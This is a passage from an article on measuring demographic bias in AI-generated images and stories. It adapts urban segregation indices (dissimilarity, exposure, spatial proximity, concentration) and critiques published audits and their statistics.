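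They describe both models as more balanced in groups, but the description fits only the first. Their test compared men with everyone else, which for Imagen 4 included 125 figures of unclear gender as well as 156 women.

Even 46 per cent doesn't show that women and men appeared together, because the counts pool everyone across the pictures. Ten all-female teams and ten all-male teams would produce the same total as twenty evenly mixed ones. The researchers did record whether each group was mixed by skin tone. About 91 per cent of the people in GPT Image 2's group pictures were in a group with more than one skin tone, against 44 per cent for Imagen 4. (The published table seems to count people, not pictures.) This is the closest any of these audits comes to measuring exposure, but it is crude, because a group of ten with one darker-skinned member counts as mixed.

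Pictures that show people together can also be more stereotyped than pictures of one person. In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, for pictures of one person and for pictures of two people, one in a stereotypically male role and the other in a stereotypically female one. Men filled the stereotypically male occupations in about 35 per cent of the single-person pictures but about 75 per cent of the pairs (converted from the published scores). Women's share of the stereotypically female occupations hardly changed, at roughly 73 to 75 per cent. A picture of a man and a woman has the most interaction between the sexes that a two-person picture can have, even if he is the chief executive and she is his assistant.

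Stories show the same pattern for ethnicity. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 short texts from five language models released in 2023. Each scenario had a neutral version and one with a hierarchy, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The prompts never mentioned race, so the researchers inferred it from first names. In the neutral classroom stories, the name Maria appeared 550 times. In the stories with a hierarchy, Maria was the struggling student 13,580 times and the star student 364 times. In one Claude 2.0 story, John tutors Maria in Spanish, although she has just moved from Mexico and Spanish is her first language.

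Shieh and colleagues counted names by role, not by pair, so an exact interaction index can't be calculated. But because only 364 Marias were star students, nearly all the struggling Marias must have shared their story with a character of another name, very often Sarah or John. On an exposure index, these stories would count as more mixing between Latino and white characters.

Calculating D with the two roles as the units reveals the problem. Only 3 per cent of the Marias in these stories were star students, compared with 65 per cent of the Sarahs, which gives a D of 0.62. An auditor who reports how often groups appear together should therefore also report which roles each group has in those outputs.

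### What the reader sees

Exposure can also refer to the person using the model. Someone who asks for a doctor in the four-occupation example sees a woman 30 per cent of the time. For a whole set of requests, the reader's exposure to women is

Σ r_i (x_i/t_i)

where r_i is the share of requests that are for occupation i. This is the formula for men's interaction with women, with users in place of the men. It is a proposal and does not come from a published audit.

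The result depends on what people ask for. If users request the four occupations equally often, their exposure to women is 0.50. If 40 per cent of requests are for doctors, 40 per cent for engineers and 10 per cent each for nurses and teachers, exposure falls to 0.32, although the model is the same. Most audits give every occupation the same weight, which does not match what real users request. The average also hides differences between individual users' experiences. A user who requests six engineers has a 53 per cent chance of seeing no women.

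In research on ranking, the ordering of search results or job candidates, "exposure" means the attention an item receives, which depends on its position because people look at the top of a list first. Suppose a search for doctors returns three men followed by one woman. The reader's exposure to women, in the segregation sense, is 25 per cent. If attention to position k is proportional to 1/log₂(k + 1), a common assumption, the woman receives about 17 per cent of the attention. Ranking researchers usually want to know whether the listed people or products get a fair chance, while the segregation measure describes what the reader sees.

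The wording of a request also affects what the reader sees. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, Kamali, Nasiri and Kamali (2026) gave the image generator Midjourney two prompts for each of 67 occupations, one naming the occupation ("portrait of a doctor") and one describing it ("someone who helps people in hospital"). Midjourney drew a man in 82.1 per cent of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7 per cent when it described the role. They generated one picture per occupation and wording, so only the totals are informative.

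*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, has become more sensitive to wording across versions. Across five phrasings of the same request, the standard deviation of men's share was 9.6 percentage points in version 1.5 and 13.3 in version 3 Medium. With 20 pictures per phrasing, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true split between men and women is even, and less when it is lopsided. The newer model's outputs are less biased on average, which leaves more room for chance variation, so some of the increase is probably noise.

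A count of women also leaves out what they are doing. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) includes pictures from several generators that drew a man or a woman as requested, but showed the man doing the job and the woman posing for the camera. A user who asked for a female mechanic might get a woman every time, but never one repairing a car.

### The objection that generated people cannot meet

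There is a serious objection to applying exposure to AI outputs at all. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Exposure matters in a city because neighbours can meet.
2. Generated characters cannot meet.
3. Therefore an exposure index has no purpose when its "residents" are generated characters.

The first premise is mostly right. The indices measure potential contact, as the U.S. Census Bureau notes, rather than actual contact, since many neighbours never speak. Exposure also matters because people who live in the same area share its schools and services, but that reason doesn't apply to generated characters either.

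The second premise has exceptions. Entezami and colleagues' student teams represent real teams, whose members would meet. Characters in the same story can talk to each other. Researchers also use language models to simulate societies. In *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024), models chose which members of an invented American population would be friends, and they paired people of the same politics too often. An exposure index calculated from those friendships would matter to anyone relying on the simulation. Still, these cases are narrow, and fictional characters don't benefit from their friendships.

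The conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that only contact between the characters is worth measuring, and readers encounter the characters too. If those encounters change what people believe about an occupation, there is a reason to measure how often readers are exposed to generated women and men. This doesn't mean that two separately generated nurses share a neighbourhood, and it supports counting which groups appear together only to the extent that readers learn something from seeing them side by side.

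Experiments suggest that such encounters affect beliefs, at least briefly. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants saw six faces at a time, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then looked at Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half. White men appeared in 85 per cent of these pictures. When participants repeated the task, they chose white men 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns instead, the share went from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent, which was not a significant change.

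AI-generated pictures can raise or lower people's estimates of a group's share of an occupation. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, showed American participants six generated pictures of people in one occupation, such as accountants, and then asked what percentage of accountants in the United States are men. Compared with people who had seen no pictures, those who saw six men gave higher estimates and those who saw three men and three women gave lower ones. Whether participants believed the pictures came from an AI or an artist made no difference. In a parallel experiment on race, a racially mixed set lowered estimates of the white share of the occupation, but six white faces did not significantly change them.

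Both studies measured judgements soon after participants saw the pictures, so neither shows how long the change lasts. Participants may simply have treated the pictures as evidence about the occupation.

The evidence is also weaker for text. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, people who looked up occupations through online images reported stronger gender associations afterwards than people who used written sources. The written-source group did not differ significantly from a control group. The study used ordinary web pages, not AI outputs, but the result is a reason for auditors to be more cautious about counting women in stories than in images.

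## Clustering: whether outputs about one group resemble each other more than outputs about another

Clustering takes into account how close units are to one another, which D and the exposure indices do not. Suppose a model recommends only women for nursing and midwifery and only men for civil and mechanical engineering. Then suppose it instead recommends only women for nursing and civil engineering and only men for midwifery and mechanical engineering. D is 1 in both cases, because the two groups have no occupation in common. But clustering is higher in the first case, because each group's two occupations are closely related, while in the second they are unrelated.

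### The checkerboard problem

Geographers call this weakness of D the checkerboard problem. *Spatial Segregation Measures* (Yao, Wong and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a 1983 article by Michael White. Imagine a city of sixteen equally populated neighbourhoods in a four-by-four grid, eight entirely Black and eight entirely white. In one version of the city, the two kinds alternate like the squares of a checkerboard. In another, the Black neighbourhoods fill the western half. D is 1 in both, although most people would call the second city more segregated.

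White's spatial proximity index, SP, distinguishes the two cities:

SP = (X·P_xx + Y·P_yy) / (T·P_tt)

X and Y are the sizes of the two groups and T is their total. P_xx is the average closeness of two members of the first group, P_yy is the same for the second group, and P_tt is the average for any two residents. Two people who live a distance d apart have a closeness of exp(−d), which is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. People in the same neighbourhood don't all live at one point, so White set the distance between them at √(0.6 × the neighbourhood's area).

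An index of 1 means that members of a group live no closer to each other than to everyone else. If each neighbourhood is one kilometre wide, the index is 1.40 for the divided city and 0.97 for the checkerboard. The checkerboard's index is slightly below 1 because the neighbourhoods nearest to any given one always belong to the other group.

These values depend on the unit of distance. Measuring in miles instead of kilometres lowers the index for the divided city from 1.40 to 1.27. The software described in *An index of spatial proximity based on White (1986) and Blau (1977)* uses kilometres, so its users get comparable figures. Hong warns in *Index of Spatial Proximity*, the manual page for another program, that results "may change drastically depending on the definition of distance".

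### From neighbourhoods to outputs

An auditor can apply the index to a model by treating each output as a point and using the similarity of two outputs in place of the closeness of two homes. This adaptation is a proposal and does not come from a published audit. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings of the two outputs point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

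Suppose a model writes many career plans for women and equally many for men. Pairs of plans for the same group have an average similarity of 0.80, and pairs for different groups average 0.60. About half of all pairs are within a group, so the average over all pairs is 0.70, and the index is 0.80/0.70 = 1.14.

Now suppose that a second embedding model gives every pair a similarity 0.4 lower. The averages fall to 0.4 within groups and 0.2 between them, and the index rises to 0.40/0.30 = 1.33. Both models rank the pairs in the same order of similarity, so the increase from 1.14 to 1.33 comes entirely from the difference in the models' scales.

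White's exponential weight solves part of this problem. If the distance between two plans is 1 minus their similarity, the index is 1.10 with either embedding model, because adding 0.4 to every distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels out. But if an embedding model doubles every distance, the index rises to 1.20. The index also depends on the unit of distance when it is used for cities, but geographers can agree to use kilometres, while embeddings have no agreed unit.

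An auditor could instead report the difference between the two averages as a fraction of the standard deviation of all the similarities. This figure stays the same if a constant is subtracted from every similarity or the scale is stretched. The auditor could also use only the order of the similarities, by counting how often an output's nearest neighbour is about the same group. If the groups have the same number of outputs and there is no clustering, this should happen about half the time. Yao and colleagues describe a geographical precedent, Richard Morrill's 1991 adjustment to D, whose only spatial input is which areas border each other.

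White's index also averages the two groups together, which can hide a difference between them. If the similarity is 0.9 among plans for women, 0.7 among plans for men, and 0.6 between the two groups, the index is again 1.14. Massey and Denton's index of relative clustering compares the groups directly, as P_xx/P_yy − 1, which is 0.29 here. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, it is zero when both groups are equally clustered. High similarity within one group may also mean that the model portrays that group narrowly, which belongs under the dimension of concentration.

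Finally, an auditor should leave out the comparison of each output with itself. Unlike a neighbourhood, which contains many people, an output is a single item, so its similarity to itself is always 1. With ten outputs per group and a similarity of 0.7 between all of them, including self-comparisons would raise the index from 1 to 1.02 and suggest clustering where there is none.

### FiSCo: comparing what the answers claim

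*Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FiSCo, a method that comes close to a clustering index. It sends a model the same request many times, changing only a name or an age, and compares the answers within and between groups. The requests ask for advice, such as how to plan a career, or for a description, such as how a named person handles teamwork, so the method covers both treatment and representation.

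FiSCo doesn't use embeddings. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and then checks, for every pair of answers, whether each claim in one is supported by the other, contradicted by it, or neither. The similarity of the two answers is the proportion of their claims that the other answer supports. FiSCo then calculates

t = (average similarity between groups − average similarity within groups) / √(σ₁²/N₁ + σ₂²/N₂)

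where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two sets of similarities and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of pairs. With ten answers per group there are 100 pairs between groups and 90 within them. This is Welch's t-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. If the result is significant at the 5 per cent level, FiSCo classifies the request as biased.

When the groups are equal in size and both methods use the same similarities, White's index is above 1 whenever FiSCo's t is negative, so the two measures match on whether the answers cluster by group. They can differ on how much, because t moves further from zero as the number of answers grows. Suppose the average similarity is 0.70 within groups and 0.68 between them, with a standard deviation of 0.2. White's index is 1.01 however many answers there are, but t is −0.7 with ten answers per group, which is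 far from significant, and −3.5 with fifty, which is highly significant. However, t doesn't change if every similarity falls by 0.4 or doubles, so it avoids the problem of scale.

Splitting answers into claims helps when two texts use similar words for different advice. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a woman plans a master's degree in computer science in one text, and a man plans one in engineering management in the other. BERTScore, a similarity measure based on embeddings, rates the pair at 0.95, and FiSCo rates it at 0.27. Xu and colleagues interpret the different degrees as a sign that the model steers women towards technical training and men towards leadership. But the woman is a software engineer and the man is a mechanical engineer, so some of the difference comes from their jobs rather than their gender.

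To test their claim-based similarity measure, Xu and colleagues asked professional annotators which of two answers was closer in meaning to a third. The measure matched the annotators' choices 80 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best embedding method. The annotators often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.395 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second test checked whether FiSCo could tell groups apart. For each question, GPT-4o wrote two sets of ten answers for one persona and a third set for a different persona. FiSCo's verdicts were correct about 70 per cent of the time. A method that always gave the same verdict would score 50 per cent if same-persona and different-persona comparisons counted equally. The best alternative, a measure of overlapping phrases, scored 67 per cent. For gender alone, cosine similarity scored 73 per cent, slightly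 above FiSCo's 70.

The personas differed in more than group membership. In a question about career planning, the woman was a recent graduate and the man was middle-aged with over ten years of experience. Advice for them should differ, so the test shows that FiSCo can detect different circumstances but doesn't show that it can detect the effect of gender alone.

FiSCo also produced many false alarms. When both sets of answers came from the same persona, it still reported a difference in 33 to 37 per cent of cases, whereas a test at the 5 per cent level should do so in about 5 per cent.

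This makes its results for actual models hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues applied FiSCo to nine models from 2024 or earlier and classified between 5 per cent of requests (Claude 3 Sonnet, gender) and 37 per cent (Mistral 7B, race) as biased. Most of the percentages are no higher than the false-alarm rate in the test, although the rate may have been lower here because the requests and settings were different. Xu and colleagues call race the most prominent bias, but the averages over the nine models are 21 per cent for race, 20 for gender and 18 for age.

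An auditor could check whether a difference between the groups might be due to chance by shuffling the group labels, randomly splitting the twenty answers into two groups a thousand times. If the random groups often differ as much as the real ones, the difference is not evidence of clustering. The same check works for White's index.

### One map of a city, many maps of the outputs

Distances between texts depend on the embedding model, so changing the model can change even which of two texts is closer to a third. Comparing the claims in the texts doesn't remove the problem, because a language model has to judge the claims. When Xu and colleagues replaced the model that checked the claims, the new similarities for 400 pairs of answers had a rank correlation of only 0.50 to 0.57 with the old ones. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order and 0 when their orders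 are unrelated.) At that level, the choice of model could easily change the result for any given request, though Xu and colleagues describe the consistency as high.

Names are a particular danger because audits often use them to signal a group. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compared three short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same in slightly different words. In the third, Alejandro hunts the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of fourteen embedding models placed the first story closer to the third than to the second, so in those models the shared name affected similarity more than the opposite plot did.

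They then took summaries of films and books and made twenty versions of each, changing only the names of people and countries. The average similarity between versions ranged from about 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the embedding model, although the plots were identical.

This effect could make White's index show clustering even when the advice is the same. Suppose an auditor uses one name for each group, and the model gives both people identical advice apart from the name. The similarity is 1 within each group. If it is 0.75 between the groups, a typical value in the film and book test, the index is 1/0.875 = 1.14, the same as in the earlier example, where the career plans differed. The figure of 0.75 probably overstates the effect of personal names, since the test also changed countries. Using many names per group would reduce the problem, but wouldn't remove it if an embedding model places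 women's names close to each other and far from men's.

Manchanda and Shivaswamy recommend deleting names before computing the embeddings. For an audit of gender, the auditor should also replace "he" and "she" with a neutral word, because the texts could otherwise cluster by pronoun.

Removing names and pronouns still leaves the associations that embedding models have learned. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) measured whether nine embedding models placed the names of occupations closer to "woman" or "man", and to "girl" or "boy". Most placed "nurse" closer to the female words and "manager" closer to the male ones, but the strength and direction of the associations varied between models. Llama 2 placed every occupation closer to the female words, including "construction worker", while BERT placed most of them closer to the male words. The results also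 depended on which gendered words were compared. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" was closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy".

An auditor comparing stories about women with stories about men might find clustering with one embedding model but not with another. The result could depend on how strongly each model associates the jobs in the stories with gender.

### Do findings survive a change of embedding model?

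In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 texts of about 30 words on Americans of four ethnic groups and two genders. They used BERT to measure how similar texts about the same group were. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans resembled each other more than texts about white Americans did, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. The difference between women and men was much smaller, at 0.037. Both the ethnic and gender differences reappeared under six alternative measures, though all six used BERT or related models and could share its biases. The study compared texts only within each group, so its results bear on relative clustering but not on White's index, which also requires comparisons between groups.

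A later study, *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), avoided embeddings by having GPT-4 complete prompts with a single word or expression and measuring how much the completions varied. The differences between groups changed greatly from prompt to prompt, and the study suggests that earlier findings may reflect bias in the embedding models rather than in the language models. That is possible, but the study also used a newer language model and single expressions instead of short texts, and either of those changes could also explain the different result.

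The largest check so far kept the outputs the same and changed only the similarity measure. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) generated 448,500 answers to open-ended prompts, using 23 models and 13 languages. They tested whether repeated answers from one model resemble each other more than answers from about three different people do. They measured similarity with an OpenAI embedding model, with two other embedding models, and without embeddings, using the proportion of four-character sequences that two answers share. The last column of the table gives the relative clustering index, calculated from the published averages with the model and the people as the two groups.

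| Measure | Similarity of one model's answers | Similarity of different people's answers | Difference | Relative clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 | 0.200 | 0.30 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 | 0.143 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.866 | 0.666 | 0.200 | 0.30 |
| Shared four-character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 | 0.141 | 1.07 |

A model's answers are more alike than people's by all four measures in each of the 13 languages. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, which could affect character overlap, but cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the difference in similarity. The size of that difference depends heavily on the measure. For the same answers, relative clustering is 0.20 with BGE-M3 and 1.07 with shared character sequences.

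The choice of similarity measure affects the rankings more than the direction of the effect. Across the 299 combinations of model and language, the differences ranked almost the same under the two alternative embedding models as under the first (correlations of 0.92 and 0.93), but less similarly under the character-based measure (0.71). When Davey and colleagues ranked the languages, leaving out Basque, the rankings from the embedding models were fairly similar (0.76 to 0.85), but their correlation with the character-based ranking was weak and not statistically significant (0.38). Basque had the smallest difference under every measure.

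Embedding models may have learned the same associations from similar text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A measure based on characters avoids those associations, but it misses similar advice given in different words and counts shared names and pronouns as similarity.

Davey and colleagues also found that different models' answers were more alike than people's answers in 12 of the 13 languages. They used only one embedding model for this comparison, so nobody knows whether the result would hold with another.

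Their study did not compare demographic groups, and the effect it tested was large. Differences between groups may be far smaller, like the gap of 0.037 standard deviations between women and men in Lee and colleagues' study. Changing the embedding model can more easily erase or reverse a small difference, so an audit of clustering needs at least two unrelated embedding models and one measure that doesn't use embeddings.

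## Concentration: how narrow a range of content a group is given

In a city, concentration is how little of the available land a group occupies. The simplest index of it is delta, which the economist Edgar Hoover proposed in 1941:

delta = ½ Σ |x_i/X − a_i/A|

As in the formula for D, x_i/X is the share of the group's members who live in area i. a_i/A is that area's share of the city's land, so delta is D with land in place of the second group. Delta is 0 when the group lives at the same density everywhere and approaches 1 as its members crowd into a tiny part of the city. The U.S. Census Bureau interprets delta as the share of the group that would have to move to reach a uniform density. It also quotes Massey and Denton's description of delta as the proportion of members living in areas of above-average density. That description is slightly wrong, because the formula also subtracts those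 areas' share of the land. If 80 per cent of a group lives on 20 per cent of the land, delta is at least 0.60 but needn't be 0.80.

Massey and Denton proposed two further indices. Absolute concentration compares the land a group occupies with the least that a group of its size could occupy, if it filled the smallest areas, and the most, if it filled the largest. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every member lives in the smallest areas. Relative concentration also accounts for the majority's land. It is 0 when the two groups are equally concentrated and positive when the minority is more concentrated.

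### Themes in place of land

For model outputs, the counterpart of a city's land could be the full range of content a model might produce about a person, divided into themes such as family, work and illness. This analogy is a proposal and does not come from a published audit.

The auditor has to give each theme a size, and the obvious choice is to count every theme as one unit. Absolute and relative concentration then can't be calculated, because their formulas divide zero by zero when all areas are the same size. Delta can still be calculated, but the result isn't reliable.

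Suppose a model writes stories about two groups, and an auditor sorts them into ten themes. Each theme has 10 per cent of the stories about group A. For group B, 40 per cent are about family, 40 per cent are about hardship, and each of the other eight themes has 2.5 per cent. Delta is 0 for A and 0.60 for B, so B appears to have a much narrower range.

A second auditor thinks "family" and "hardship" are too broad and divides each into four sub-themes, making sixteen themes in all. Each group's stories happen to split evenly among the sub-themes. B now has 10 per cent of its stories in each of the eight new themes and 2.5 per cent in each of the eight old ones, while A has the reverse, so delta is 0.30 for both groups. If a third auditor divides family and hardship into sixteen sub-themes each, again with even splits, B's stories are spread evenly over forty themes and A looks narrow.

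| Number of themes | Delta, group A | Delta, group B | Effective number of themes, A | Effective number of themes, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 0 | 17.4 | 40 |

The three auditors read the same stories. (The last two columns come from entropy, discussed below.)

When an auditor divides "family" into four themes and counts each as one unit, family counts as four units instead of one. Dividing a census tract into four doesn't change the total area, because each new tract gets part of the original land. Themes have no equivalent of land area, since nobody can measure how much there is to say about family compared with work.

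Even when software divides the texts into themes, somebody has to choose how fine the themes should be. In *Unequal Voices*, Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) used a program that groups similar texts into topics, with a minimum of 150 texts per topic. They chose that minimum because it had produced distinct topics and the most stable scores in preliminary experiments. That is a sensible way to choose, but another minimum would produce different topics.

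An auditor could instead lay a grid over an embedding space and treat each cell as a parcel of land, but delta would then be close to 1 for every group. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and cutting each of 300 dimensions in half gives about 10⁹⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty.

A better option is to give each theme the share it has in a set of reference texts, such as real people's descriptions of themselves. Dividing a theme then divides its share too. If the reference texts are spread evenly over the ten themes and over the sub-themes within each, delta stays at 0 for A and 0.60 for B however finely the auditor divides the themes. Delta is then in effect the dissimilarity index between the generated stories and the reference texts, so it depends on whose texts the auditor chooses. Ghosal and colleagues note that queer people in India are more likely than others to face discrimination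 at work, so a model that wrote about this realistically might look narrow beside texts from the general population.

### Measures without areas

Entropy can be calculated from the share of stories in each theme alone, without land areas. Van der Linden and colleagues used it to show how little the gender of generated personas varies within an occupation. It is easier to interpret when converted into an effective number of themes, meaning the number of equally common themes that would give the same entropy. With the original ten themes, this number is 10 for group A and 4.4 for group B.

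But entropy still requires a list of themes, and it treats any two of them as equally different. If the auditor lists grandmothers, aunts and shipwrecks as separate themes, a story about a grandmother counts as being as different from one about an aunt as from one about a shipwreck. As a result, the ranking of A and B reverses in the table just as it does with delta.

To calculate average pairwise similarity, the auditor compares every story about a group with every other story about it and averages the similarity scores, without using areas or themes. Suppose two stories with the same original theme have a similarity of 0.8 and two with different themes have 0.4. The average is then 0.44 for group A and 0.53 for group B, and relabeling the themes doesn't change it because the calculation doesn't use the labels. But the auditor has to trust the similarity scores, which depend on the embedding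 model.

Two groups can also have the same average similarity even though their stories are distributed differently. If half the stories about one group follow one stock plot and half follow another, the similarity might be 0.9 within each plot and 0.3 between them, for an average of about 0.6. A second group gets the same score if every pair of its stories has a similarity of 0.6. Most readers would probably call the first group's portrayal narrower.

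Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a context, so the people affected should specify which differences matter and how to measure them. In one experiment, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for a love story about a nurse and usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse a man, more of the couples were of the same sex. Rios-Sialer interprets this as a biased association between male nurses and same-sex relationships, but an auditor who counted only types of couple might conclude that the model gives male nurses a wider range.

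### Studies of homogeneity bias

The closest research to an audit of concentration is on homogeneity bias, the tendency to portray members of some groups as more alike than members of others. The idea comes from social psychology, where experiments have found that people tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own. But members of socially subordinate groups often see their own group as the more uniform one.

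Lee and colleagues designed their GPT-3.5 study, described in the section on clustering, to test whether a language model has a similar bias. They requested thirteen kinds of text, including biographies, horror stories and social media profiles, for every combination of ethnicity and gender, and collected 500 texts of each kind. They measured the similarity of every pair of texts written from the same prompt.

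Even the largest ethnic difference, 0.33 standard deviations, leaves a good deal of overlap between groups. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 60 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The gender difference was much smaller and came almost entirely from texts about Hispanic Americans, where it was about 0.12 standard deviations. It was about 0.01 for African and Asian Americans and effectively zero for white Americans.

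Lee and colleagues also checked whether shared themes explained the ethnic differences. The model wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to an ethnic minority. But texts about minorities were more alike even among texts about hardship, and also among texts about other things. An index based on themes, such as delta or entropy, would not measure this greater similarity within themes.

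Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, extended the work to fifteen combinations of ethnicity and gender and to five open models from 2024 and 2025. They instructed each model to describe itself as a member of a group, removed words that revealed the group, and measured the average distance between the descriptions. Descriptions of nonbinary personas varied the least, and those of male personas were among the most varied. Descriptions of Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas also varied less than those of other ethnic groups. They rescaled the scores within each model to run from 0 to 1, so the results rank the groups but don't show the size of the gaps between them.

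They also found that differences between groups shrank when the prompt signalled identity with a name, such as "Ms. Hernandez", instead of a label, such as "a Hispanic woman". An auditor who uses only labels may therefore overestimate how narrowly a model portrays people in ordinary use, where users are more likely to mention a name.

Ghosal and colleagues compared topics instead of similarity. Four open models played or described people in five everyday situations, such as talking to a doctor or a landlord. The prompts identified some of these people as queer, some as not queer, and some only as "a man", "a woman" or "a person". The measure, topic divergence, is 0 when two groups' texts have the same distribution of topics and rises as the distributions differ. In every model and situation, texts about queer people diverged significantly from the others.

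Topic divergence avoids the problem of areas because it doesn't change when themes are divided as in the example of groups A and B. But swapping A and B doesn't change it either, so it can't show which group has the narrower range. The evidence of narrowness comes from the topics themselves. Queer patients' conversations with doctors were disproportionately about sexual health or gender transition, while other patients discussed a broader range of complaints. Letters of recommendation shared many topics across groups, so the narrowing depends on the situation.

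### Changing the sampling settings

If a model's stories about one group are too alike, an obvious remedy is to make its choice of words more random. Raising the temperature setting makes improbable words more likely. The top p setting limits the model to the most probable words, those whose probabilities add up to p, so lowering it makes the choice less random.

Lee (2025) later tested both settings in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*. Lee showed GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, computer-generated faces of Black and white men and women and asked for a 50-word story about each person, collecting 3,000 stories per setting. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more similar to one another the stories about Black people were than those about white people, and the stories about women than those about men.

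| Temperature | Black compared with white | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 1 (default) | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.06 | 0.26 |

Across five values of top p, the racial difference ranged from 0.09 to 0.42 and the gender difference from 0.35 to 0.43. Lee concludes that the bias is robust, because 19 of the 20 differences were in the expected direction.

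The direction of the racial difference is stable, but its size is less certain. At the default settings, the gender difference was 0.43 in both experiments, but the racial difference was 0.25 in one and 0.16 in the other. The reported standard errors are only about 0.002, which is probably too small, because the 1.1 million or so pairs come from just 3,000 stories. Each story appears in hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The gap of 0.09 between the two runs is larger than the racial difference at either temperature 1.5 (0.05) or temperature 2 (−0.06), so the apparent reversal could be noise. High temperatures also make text less coherent, which limits what a result at temperature 2 can show about how a model portrays people.

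The gender difference is much larger here than the 0.037 that Lee and colleagues found with GPT-3.5, and it exceeds the racial difference at every temperature. The studies used different models, embedding methods and ways of signalling identity, any of which could explain the discrepancy. An auditor therefore can't assume that the size of a homogeneity bias, or even which groups it affects most, will carry over from one model to another.

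It is unclear why randomness helps so little. In the first version of their paper, Lee and Jeon (2025) proposed that models choose words more predictably when writing about marginalised groups, and reported this pattern in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2. They rejected that explanation in a later version, which covers six models.

Sampling settings have little effect on the variety of stories in general, either. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested twenty combinations of temperature and top p on versions of the open model OLMo. Only one version, which had been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), responded appreciably. Its self-similarity score fell from 99.2 to 76.9 as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. The study did not compare demographic groups.

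### Narrow for one group or for everyone

Homogeneity bias, like relative concentration, is a difference between groups, so a model can have none and still portray every group narrowly. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, sampled 20,000 stories from four current models and found that eleven words, including the names Elias and Mara and professions such as clockmaker and librarian, appeared in 88.3 per cent of them. A comparison between groups would not detect this repetition if it were equally common in stories about each group.

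To measure how narrow a portrayal is in absolute terms, an auditor needs a comparison, usually answers from real people. Surveys are convenient because their answer options serve as ready-made areas. Someone still chose those options, but the auditor can't adjust them after seeing the outputs. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with human participants using four measures of diversity. By nearly all of these measures, the models' answers were less varied on every question. When given a question with five options 100 times, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of them.

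But such comparisons may be unfair to the model. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared about 300 people per topic with one model that received only a group label, such as "You are a Republican". Like the human answers, the model's were about as similar between groups as within them, but they lacked the variation found between individual people. The study acknowledges that the prompts may be partly to blame, since they included none of the differences in life experience that shape people's answers. A fairer test would give the model a different biography for each person in the human sample.

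The amount of text about a group also affects these measures. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, distinguishes erasure, where a group hardly appears in a model's outputs, from stereotyping, where it appears in a reductive form. Concentration concerns stereotyping, but erasure can distort its measurement. If a model writes only five stories about a group, they can cover at most five of ten themes, and delta can't be lower than 0.50 however different the stories are. An auditor should therefore request the same number of stories about each group before comparing the range of themes, and separately report how often each group appears when the prompt doesn't mention it.

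## Centralisation: how far a group lies from the model's default

Centralisation is how near a group lives to the centre of a city. Two groups that occupy equally little land are equally concentrated, but if one lives in the middle of the city and the other on its edge, the one in the middle is more centralised.

### Why the centre mattered

Massey and Denton wrote when many American city centres were in decline. Schuetz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2017) recount in *Are Central Cities Poor and Non-White?* that poorer and non-white residents lived near the centre for so much of the twentieth century that people came to use "inner city" to mean poverty as much as a location.

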